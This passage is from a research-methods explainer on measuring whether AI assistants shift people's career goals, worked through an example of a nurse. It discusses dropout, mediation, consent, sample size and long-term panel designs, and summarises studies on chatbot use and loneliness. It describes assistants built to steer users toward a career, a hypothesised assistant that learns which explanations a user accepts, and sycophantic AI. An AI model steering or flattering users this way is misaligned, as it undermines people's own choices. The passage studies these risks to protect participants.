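| No chatbot | 94% | 6 minutes |
| Could click to ask a chatbot | 83% | 7 minutes |
| Had to message a chatbot before each answer | 70% | 10 minutes |
| Had to message a chatbot that encouraged reflection | 65% | 10 minutes |

The groups that had to use a chatbot spent longer waiting for replies, and more of their members gave up. People who finished were younger on average than those who didn't, less likely to have a job and more likely to have an above-average income. They may also have differed in patience, and BIT couldn't adjust for traits it hadn't measured.

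BIT estimated how much this could matter by adapting a method called Lee bounds. Suppose 100 nurses get no help and 100 use an assistant. In the first group, 94 finish and 40 of them (43%) choose management. In the second, 70 finish and 35 of them (50%) choose management. The assistant seems to raise the share choosing management by about 7 percentage points. But the first group includes 24 extra finishers, who might have given up if they had used the assistant.

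The method removes 24 people from the first group in the two most extreme ways. If none of them had chosen management, the first group's share becomes 40 out of 70, or 57%, and the assistant seems to reduce interest in management by 7 points. If all of them had chosen it, the share becomes 16 out of 70, or 23%, and the assistant seems to add 27 points. The true effect on people who would finish with or without the assistant could be anywhere between these two estimates, assuming nobody would finish only if they had to use the assistant. BIT found that some of its own results could shrink substantially or reverse under such worst-case assumptions.

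Preventing dropout is better than correcting for it. The researchers could assign nurses to groups only after the nurses complete the first survey, make every session equally long, and follow up with everyone assigned, including those who quit halfway. The direction test helps because both assistants take the same effort to use. Dropout could still be uneven if, for example, nurses who dislike the idea of management leave when the assistant keeps mentioning it.

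### Why mediation can't settle how a change happened

If the assistant does change people's goals, researchers may use mediation analysis to find out how. Its weakness is that random assignment covers only the first of its two steps.

In the coaching trial, talking to the coach raised felt accountability by 0.51 points compared with the questionnaire. The trial randomly assigned who got the coach, so this estimate is fairly secure, apart from the problem of dropout. Each extra point of accountability was associated with about 0.3 points more progress, and multiplying the two figures gives the published indirect effect of 0.15. But the trial did not randomly assign how accountable people felt. Conscientious people may both feel more accountable and get more done, in which case making someone else feel more accountable might not increase their progress.

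The estimates can also depend on which intermediate steps researchers include. When Schimpf and colleagues added the specificity of people's goals in an exploratory analysis, they estimated indirect effects of 0.14 points through accountability and 0.27 through specificity. The total is 0.41 points, but the coach group was only 0.11 points ahead in the full sample. Either something else about the coach had a negative effect or at least one estimate is too high, and we can't tell which from this trial.

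A better test would also randomize the intermediate step. Researchers could tell half of the nurses in each group that someone will ask about their progress in two weeks, while the other half would expect no follow-up. Ownership is harder to isolate. Researchers could let half of the nurses rewrite a suggested goal, but rewriting might also make the goal more suitable, which could affect what they do whether or not it feels more like their own.

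### Consent and debriefing

An experiment that deliberately tries to change people's careers needs stronger protections than one about petitions. Nurses can't give meaningful consent if the researchers explain nothing, but they may watch for the influence and resist it if they are told everything at the start. As a compromise, the researchers can say in advance that some assistants may favour certain careers and that they will reveal the details in two weeks. Nurses who dislike the idea can decline, although those who remain may be unusually comfortable with being influenced.

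The researchers should also make sure no participant does anything hard to undo. They could measure whether people sign up for a free evening course, but shouldn't use a deposit on a three-year degree as an outcome. Two weeks is long enough for a nurse to hand in her notice, so the consent form should advise participants against major decisions before the debriefing, and they should be able to contact the researchers sooner. Delaying the debriefing further would show more about whether the change lasts, but would also leave participants longer under an influence they might reject.

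Akbulut and colleagues debriefed participants with a video and written text, then gave them a compulsory quiz to check their understanding. Understanding may not be enough, since the autocomplete experiments suggest that people can learn about a bias and still keep the opinion it produced. The nurses should therefore get balanced information about both careers and the offer of a conversation with an independent adviser. The researchers could also contact them later to see whether anyone regrets a decision.

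### How many people the experiment needs

The sample size depends on the smallest effect the researchers want to detect. By convention, they aim for 80% power, which means that an effect of that size would produce a statistically significant result four times out of five. For a comparison of two equal groups at the usual 5% significance level, the approximate number needed in each is:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

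The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. If nurses' scores have a standard deviation of 20, the 6-point direction effect in the example is a d of 0.30, and each group needs 15.7 / 0.09, or about 175 people. Chi and colleagues calculated 176 for the same effect size. A 2-point effect is a d of 0.10, and each group needs about 1,570 people, nine times as many, because the formula divides by the square of d.

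These are the numbers of people who must complete the follow-up, so researchers have to recruit more. Chi and colleagues kept 70.6% of their participants for two weeks. At that rate, researchers would have to recruit about 250 people per group to detect the larger effect and 2,220 to detect the smaller one. Adjusting for scores recorded before the session makes the comparison more precise, which reduces the number needed. If earlier and later scores correlate at .7, researchers need only 1 − 0.7² = 51% as many people, or about 90 and 800 per group completing the follow-up.

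Without the adjustment, the six groups would need 1,050 nurses to finish the study to detect a d of 0.30, and 9,420 to detect a d of 0.10. The human advisers would be the most expensive part, since the larger sample would require 1,570 conversations of 20 minutes, or more than 520 hours. A sensible compromise would be to put most of the nurses in the two groups whose assistants favour a career, preregister the direction effect at two weeks as the main result, and accept less precise estimates for the other comparisons.

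A small experiment that finds no effect is weak evidence that there is none. If 175 nurses per group showed no difference between the two assistants, the 95% confidence interval would still run from about −0.21 to 0.21 standard deviations. On the nurses' scale, the choice of assistant could make a difference of up to 4 points in either direction.

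## How can goal changes be followed over weeks and years?

Two weeks after talking to the assistant, the nurse may still want the management degree. By the following winter, she may have forgotten about it, come to love the course, or be halfway through and wish she had never applied. Researchers can't distinguish these outcomes with a two-week follow-up, such as the one Chi and colleagues used for AI-written goals. They have to keep asking participants about their goals and look for different signs of each outcome.

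| What happens | What repeated surveys would show |
|---|---|
| The new goal fades | She ranks it lower each time, or stops listing it without having achieved it |
| She internalizes it | She reports less guilt and pressure, and more interest and conviction |
| She regrets it | She is still pursuing it, or has finished, but says she would now choose differently |
| The assistant's influence accumulates | The gap between people who use the assistant and similar people who don't keeps growing |

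Gradual change is especially hard to detect because each conversation may look harmless. In *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, Li, Jiang and Liu (2026) imagine someone who keeps asking an assistant whether a disagreement proves that other people can't be trusted. Each reply is sympathetic and plausible, but over many sessions the assistant learns which explanations the person accepts and offers more of them. Li, Jiang and Liu haven't observed this, but present it as a risk to investigate. Similarly, an assistant that remembers the nurse's complaints might bring up management a little more readily each week. She would then ask more about it, and her questions could be mistaken for evidence of a long-standing interest.

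Researchers who have followed AI users over time have mostly measured loneliness, well-being and whom people turn to for support, rather than goals. A study of goals could use the same methods and would face the same problems.

### A month of daily conversations

*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* reports a 28-day trial that Shi, Fang and colleagues ran with OpenAI. An earlier paper, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), reports other results from the same 981 people.

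Participants agreed to talk to ChatGPT, running on GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day for a month. The researchers randomly assigned each person to text or one of two voices, and to one of three kinds of topic. Some got a daily personal prompt, such as reflecting on what they were most grateful for. Others got a non-personal one, such as how historical events shaped modern technology, and the rest talked about whatever they liked. Before and after the month, participants said whom they would choose to talk to about personal issues, and they could pick both AI and people.

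| Assigned topic | Would choose AI, before | Would choose AI, after | Would choose a person, before | Would choose a person, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% | 43.2% | 82.6% | 72.3% |
| Anything they liked | 24.9% | 34.4% | 80.5% | 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% | 19.0% | 83.1% | 81.6% |
| Everyone | 25.4% | 31.9% | 82.1% | 76.5% |

Personal conversations with AI apparently changed whom people wanted to confide in. Daily use alone doesn't seem to have done so, because people who discussed technology and history barely changed. The groups should have started out alike, but 31.6% of the personal group already favoured AI, compared with 20.2% of the non-personal group. Chance would rarely produce such a large gap in groups of this size. Only 981 of the 2,539 people who enrolled remained in the analysis, so different kinds of people may have stayed in each group. Shi and colleagues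 adjusted for people's starting preferences, but not for unmeasured differences.

In two shorter experiments from the same paper, participants described a recent emotional experience and said whether they would rather discuss it with an AI or a stranger. The researchers then randomly assigned them to talk with one or the other for five minutes. People clearly preferred the AI's support to a stranger's only if they had asked for the AI. Yet even those who had wanted a human became more likely to choose an AI next time if they had just talked to one. They made that choice within minutes of the conversation, so the experiments couldn't show whether the effect would last. The month-long trial suggests that it can, at least in what people say they would do.

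### Assigned use and voluntary use

Fang and colleagues measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use of it. By the end, participants were on average slightly less lonely and socialised slightly less. Because everyone had used a chatbot, holidays or the time of year could explain both changes.

The researchers assigned the topics, but participants chose how long to talk. Their averages ranged from about one minute a day to almost 28. Those who talked for longer ended up lonelier, socialised less and depended more on the chatbot, even after adjusting for their starting levels. This doesn't show that longer conversations cause loneliness, because people who were having a lonely month may have talked more as a result.

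The comparison between assigned topics is better evidence of cause. People with personal prompts ended up slightly lonelier than people who chose their own topics, but less emotionally dependent on the chatbot. However, Fang and colleagues adjusted these results for how long people talked, which the topic affected. People who chose their own topics averaged 6.0 minutes a day, compared with 5.1 for those with personal prompts. Adjusting for something that the assigned topic affected can undo some of the balance that random assignment created.

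Together, the two papers suggest that people can become more eager to confide in an AI without becoming emotionally dependent on it. A preference about whom to confide in could affect people's goals later, though it is not itself a goal. If the nurse takes her worries to a chatbot instead of her sister, she will hear fewer ideas from someone who has known her for thirty years. The survey also asked whom people would choose to talk to about their future plans, which is closer to her case, but the published analysis concentrates on personal issues.

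The assistant's behavior may matter too. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) includes a three-week experiment with a sample chosen to match the US population. By the end, people who used a sycophantic AI were nearly as likely to seek personal advice from it as from close friends and family. They also reported less satisfaction with their real-world interactions.

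### Five days with a personalised assistant

Akbulut and colleagues compared three versions of an assistant in *Tailored to you*, the five-day study of relationship advice. One received summaries of the user's earlier conversations, another received a profile based on a long questionnaire, and the third had no information about the user.

On the first day, people with either kind of personalised assistant were less willing to take its advice than people with the ordinary one (d = −0.35 with memory and −0.41 with the questionnaire). Willingness rose in every group over the following days, and it rose faster in the questionnaire group. The researchers estimate that about half of that group's initial gap had closed by the fifth day. A researcher who measured only the first day would have missed this and might have concluded that personalisation makes people resist advice. The first-day result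 for the memory group is odd, because the assistant had nothing to remember yet. Its instructions differed from the ordinary assistant's, and their wording may have put people off.

Since everyone used an AI, the general rise could have come from the conversations or from answering the same questions five days in a row. The groups also didn't differ in how much they regretted what they had shared or decided during the study. This is unsurprising, since five days is seldom long enough for people to regret a major decision.

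In one daily task, participants came close to describing their goals when they drew up a "blueprint" for a future relationship, based on the ideals they valued most. If they had written one before the first conversation and another a month after the last, independent raters could have compared the two. The study instead measured participants' views of the assistant, what they disclosed to it, and their attitudes to asking for advice.

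### A year with AI companions

The longest of these studies had the least control over what people did. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 American users of Character.AI, where people chat with characters that may act as friends, partners or mentors. About a year later, 439 of them answered a second survey, including 108 who had stopped using chatbots.

People who used the chatbots intensively at the start tended to use them more for companionship a year later and to share more about themselves. Among the 331 who were still using chatbots, the number who mentioned companionship when describing the relationship rose from 173 to 217. This is the closest the study comes to showing a change of goal, since some people who came for entertainment may have ended up wanting company. But that would be a change in what they wanted from a chatbot rather than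 in their goals in life.

People who kept using chatbots also tended to have lower well-being and to spend less time with others in person. Zhang and colleagues interpret this as a sign that chatbots may displace human company. But they asked about time with others only in the second survey, so they can't show that it had fallen. People may instead have turned to chatbots because they already had little company.

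### Asking about goals again and again

Researchers could study goals directly by repeating a goal inventory. Every three months, the nurse would list and rank her goals without seeing her earlier answers, which could prompt her to repeat them. She would then see her previous list and mark each goal on it as achieved, still active, reworded, postponed or abandoned. Researchers need these marks because a goal can disappear from the list either when she gives it up or when she achieves it.

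She should also rate her reasons for each goal every time. Suppose she first rates guilt at 4 and conviction at 2 as reasons for pursuing the degree, and nine months later rates guilt at 1 and conviction at 5. That would be good evidence that she has internalized the goal, though it wouldn't show that she would have chosen it without the assistant.

Surveys three months apart miss what happens in between. Experience sampling can record it by asking people a few short questions during daily life. Each evening, the nurse could report on her phone what she most wants to change about her work, whether she has discussed it with anyone, and whether that was a person or an AI. Her answers might show that her interest in management rises after each conversation with the assistant and falls after each good shift. She would probably not remember these January changes when surveyed in March.

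The pattern alone wouldn't show that the conversations caused the jumps, since after a terrible night she might both turn to the chatbot and want to leave the ward. Daily questions about a degree could also keep her thinking about it. Researchers could reduce this risk by asking about work in general and by questioning a random half of the participants far less often.

A diary can capture more detail. For *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (2026), researchers asked 11 people in South Korea who relied heavily on language models to give them up for four days. Participants wrote at least five diary entries a day and then gave interviews. A study this small, with no comparison group, can't estimate an effect, but it can help researchers decide what to ask in a larger one.

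If researchers also randomly assign people to different assistants, they can test whether the gap between the groups grows or shrinks over time. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) did this over 20 daily sessions, varying how strongly the AI tried to build a relationship with the user. The same analysis would work for how highly people rank a career goal.

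### Encouraging people to use AI

Researchers can encourage a random half of a group of nurses to discuss their careers with an AI for a year, for example by offering a free subscription and sending monthly reminders. Requiring or preventing these discussions would be hard. Some encouraged nurses will ignore the offer, and some of the others will use AI anyway, but the two groups are still comparable because researchers assigned the encouragement at random.

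Suppose 55% of the encouraged nurses discuss their careers with an AI, compared with 30% of the rest. A year later, management is the first choice of 15% of the encouraged group and 12% of the other. The encouragement raised use by 25 percentage points and interest in management by three. If it worked only by getting people to use AI, the effect of use is:

effect of use = difference in outcome / difference in use = 3 / 0.25 = 12 percentage points

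This estimate applies only to nurses who used AI because they were encouraged to, not to those who would have used it anyway or those who never would have. Dividing by 0.25 also multiplies any error in the three-point difference by four, so the study has to be large.

*Directional AI Advice* (2026) used this method in healthcare. Only 17.1% of the patients who were offered a chatbot used it. Among patients who used it because of the offer, using the chatbot raised the chance of a diagnostic test by an estimated 16.1 percentage points. Effects on these users were about five times as large as the average effects of offering access.

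The calculation fails if the encouragement affects people in some other way. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment in customer service at Alibaba, raises the concern that access to an assistant could affect workers even when they don't use its suggestions. The problem would be worse with nurses, because reminding them every month to discuss their careers also prompts them to think about their careers. The other half should therefore get equally frequent reminders to think about their careers, with no mention of AI.

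### Paying people to stop

Encouraging people to use AI works best with those who don't already use it much, and there are fewer of them every year. With regular users, researchers can instead randomly assign people to give up AI. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, did this with 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. One group gave up AI assistants for 14 days and the other for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 websites, and people who complied with the two-week ban received $80.

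The comparison group also stopped for a day so that both groups would give something up. If only one group had, its members might have guessed what the researchers expected, and disappointed members of the other group might have been more likely to quit.

Over the two weeks, people in the longer ban became less lonely than the comparison group (by 0.10 standard deviations) and saw more people in person. In daily surveys, the gap between the two groups in the number of people they interacted with widened as the ban went on. Some participants said they had asked friends, relatives or colleagues questions they would normally have asked an AI.

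The outcomes closest to goals were how autonomous and competent people felt. The groups did not differ detectably on either at the end of the ban, but two weeks later, people from the longer ban scored 0.18 standard deviations higher on both. Zhao and colleagues suggest that such effects may take time to develop. That is possible, but the result for autonomy only just met the threshold for significance after they corrected for testing several outcomes, and almost 30% of participants had dropped out by the follow-up. The questions also concerned autonomy as a psychological need, and people could feel freer without having changed their goals.

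Adding a goal inventory would make this design much more useful for studying goal changes. If nurses who gave up AI lost interest in management faster than nurses who kept using it, the conversations with AI must have been helping to sustain that interest. If both groups stayed equally interested, the goal would no longer seem to depend on the assistant. Neither result would show where the goal first came from.

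Withdrawing an assistant could also show whether it is helping someone hold on to an old goal. Beacock and colleagues interviewed an early-career musician who said that a chatbot's validation reminded her that her dreams were worth pursuing. She might have given them up without it.

People in such studies are not typical of all users. Everyone in Zhao and colleagues' experiment was willing to give up AI for $40 a week, so the people who depend on it most may not have taken part.

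### Separating a person's changes from differences between people

Sometimes researchers can't randomize anything and can only survey the same people repeatedly. They may find that nurses who talk to AI more are also more interested in management. The conversations could be increasing that interest, or ambitious nurses could always be more interested in both AI and management. In the second case, a nurse who talked to AI more than usual would not become more interested in management.

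Older panel models, which use one survey's answers to predict the next, mix these two patterns together. A newer one, the random-intercept cross-lagged panel model, separates them. *Testing for Within × Within and Between × Within Moderation* sets out how it divides every score into parts:

score = average for everyone at that time + the person's usual difference from the average + what is left over

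*Re-examining the pain–depression vicious cycle in knee osteoarthritis* notes that researchers need at least three surveys to separate a person's usual level from a temporary rise or fall. The Character.AI study had only two, so its researchers can't make that distinction.

For example, an invented nurse answers in January, April and July. For simplicity, her usual difference here is the average of her three differences, whereas the real model estimates it from everyone's data.

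| | January | April | July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her conversations with AI about work that month | 8 | 12 | 10 |
| Average for all nurses | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Her difference from the average | +4 | +7 | +4 |
| Left over after subtracting her usual +5 | −1 | +2 | −1 |
| Her interest in management (0–100) | 68 | 70 | 78 |
| Average for all nurses | 50 | 52 | 54 |
| Her difference from the average | +18 | +18 | +24 |
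| Left over after subtracting her usual +20 | −2 | −2 | +4 |

Her interest in management rose by 10 points between January and July, but the average nurse's rose by four, so only six points are particular to her. She is also always a heavy user and keen on management, which doesn't show that one causes the other. The informative changes are those that remain after subtracting the average trend and her own usual levels. In April, she had two more conversations than usual, and in July her interest was four points above its usual level.

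One nurse could show this pattern by chance, so the model estimates whether it holds across hundreds of people. Someone whose interest was unusually high in April may still be above her usual level in July, and the model accounts for this. It also tests the reverse, whether unusually high interest comes before unusually heavy use. If it does, nurses may be consulting the assistant about a goal they have already adopted.

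*Changes in Size and Interpretation of Parameter Estimates in Within-Person Models* explains the main advantage of comparing people with their own usual levels, which is that it adjusts for any stable difference between people whose influence stays constant, even one that nobody measured. The nurse's upbringing and temperament therefore can't explain the pattern, but a run of bad shifts in April could, because it might lead both to more conversations and to a growing wish to leave.

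The model also misses lasting changes in goals that happened before the study. Suppose an assistant permanently raised the nurse's interest in management in December, a month before the first survey. The model would treat the increase as part of her usual level and remove it. It is better at detecting temporary influences during a study than at detecting goals that people have already fully internalized.

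The model's assumptions are also controversial. *Problematic smartphone use and academic procrastination over an academic year* cites work suggesting that the stable differences the model estimates may be partly illusory if it is wrong, and that the model can be unstable in small samples with fewer than four surveys. It needs at least three surveys, but researchers would do better to plan for five or six.

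### What goes wrong in long studies

More participants drop out as a study goes on, and it could lose the people whose lives changed most. A nurse who has moved into management, for example, may have a new email address and no time for surveys. In the Character.AI study, almost 60% of the original participants had left the recruitment website by the time of the second survey. People who returned had started with lower well-being and less intensive use. Zhang and colleagues estimated each person's chance of returning from their answers to the first survey and adjusted for it, but this can't account for causes of dropout that the first survey didn't cover.

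A study can lose more people from the group with the easier task. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, 86% of those banned from using AI for two weeks completed the survey at the end of the ban, compared with 74% of those banned for a day. Payment may explain the difference, since the one-day group could earn a bonus of only $5.71. It would be fairer to pay both groups equally for answering surveys and to pay separately for giving up AI.

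People may also come to use a rating scale differently. In January, the nurse rates her commitment to management at 6 out of 7 because she has read about it and likes the idea. By July, she has shadowed a ward manager, enrolled on a course and met people who have wanted the job since school. She now rates herself 5, though she is doing far more to pursue it. To detect this, researchers could have her also rate the commitment of fictional nurses, using the same short descriptions each time. If those ratings fall too, her standards have risen. Asking what she did, such as whether she attended a class, avoids much of the problem.

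The assistant may change during the study as well. Zhang and colleagues had no access to Character.AI's internal updates, so they couldn't tell whether any had affected their results. A company could make its assistant more or less likely to give career advice halfway through a study, and every participant would experience the change at once. In an experiment, researchers can keep the same version throughout, although after a year they would be studying an assistant that few people still use. If the version does change, they should record which one each person used and when.

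People in a group without AI may use it anyway. About 19% of those who finished Zhao and colleagues' two-week ban had broken it. The researchers could detect ChatGPT messages from any device, but if a participant used a different chatbot on her phone, they would know only if she told them. The analysis should compare people by the group they were assigned to, whether or not they obeyed the ban, because people who obey a ban may differ from people who don't. Akbulut and colleagues recorded AI use outside their study and found that adjusting for it didn't change their results.

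### Ordinary changes of mind

People often revise their goals because they have children, fall ill, get promoted or grow bored. One woman in Singapore told Beacock and colleagues that she had become "quite different" since she began using AI, and credited it with speeding up her career. She may be right, but people early in their careers often change a great deal without AI.

Researchers need to know how often similar people change their goals without the assistant. Suppose 36% of nurses given access to an assistant have a different first-choice career a year later, compared with 30% of a randomly chosen group without access. The assistant's net effect is six percentage points, not 36. The two groups' inventories would also show whether the assistant affected which goals people moved toward. Both groups might change equally often, but those with an assistant might move toward management and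 the others toward part-time work. Comparing only the number of changes would miss that difference.

A diary of major events can help researchers interpret the results. However, they shouldn't exclude every nurse who was promoted or moved house, because the assistant may have encouraged her to apply for the promotion or to move.

Giving people access to AI at different times lets researchers separate its effects from those of other events. For example, they could randomly assign nurses to get access to an assistant in January, April or July. If a hospital announces pay cuts in May, all three groups may start thinking about leaving that month. But if access to the assistant is responsible, interest in leaving should rise first in the January group, then in the April group and last in the July group.

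The size of the gap between nurses with access and nurses without it can then show what becomes of the influence:

| Extra interest in management among nurses with access | After two weeks | After three months | After a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| The influence fades | 6 points | 2 points | 0 points |
| It lasts | 6 points | 6 points | 6 points |
| It grows | 2 points | 5 points | 9 points |

To compare nurses with and without the assistant over the whole year, researchers would have to keep some nurses without access throughout. A growing gap between the two groups wouldn't prove that each conversation added to the effect of the last. One conversation might have led a nurse to enrol on a course, where her classmates and tutors then changed her goals further. Researchers could test this by withdrawing the assistant after three months from a random half of the nurses who had it. If both halves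 kept diverging equally fast from the nurses who never had access, later conversations would not be the cause.

A year is too long to leave nurses unaware that an assistant favours a career, so researchers should instead vary which nurses can use an ordinary assistant and tell everyone what the study is about. They could then ask every nurse, with or without access, whether she regrets taking up or dropping any goals. People also regret career choices they made without AI, so researchers can learn little from regret among the assistant's users until they compare it with regret among the other nurses.
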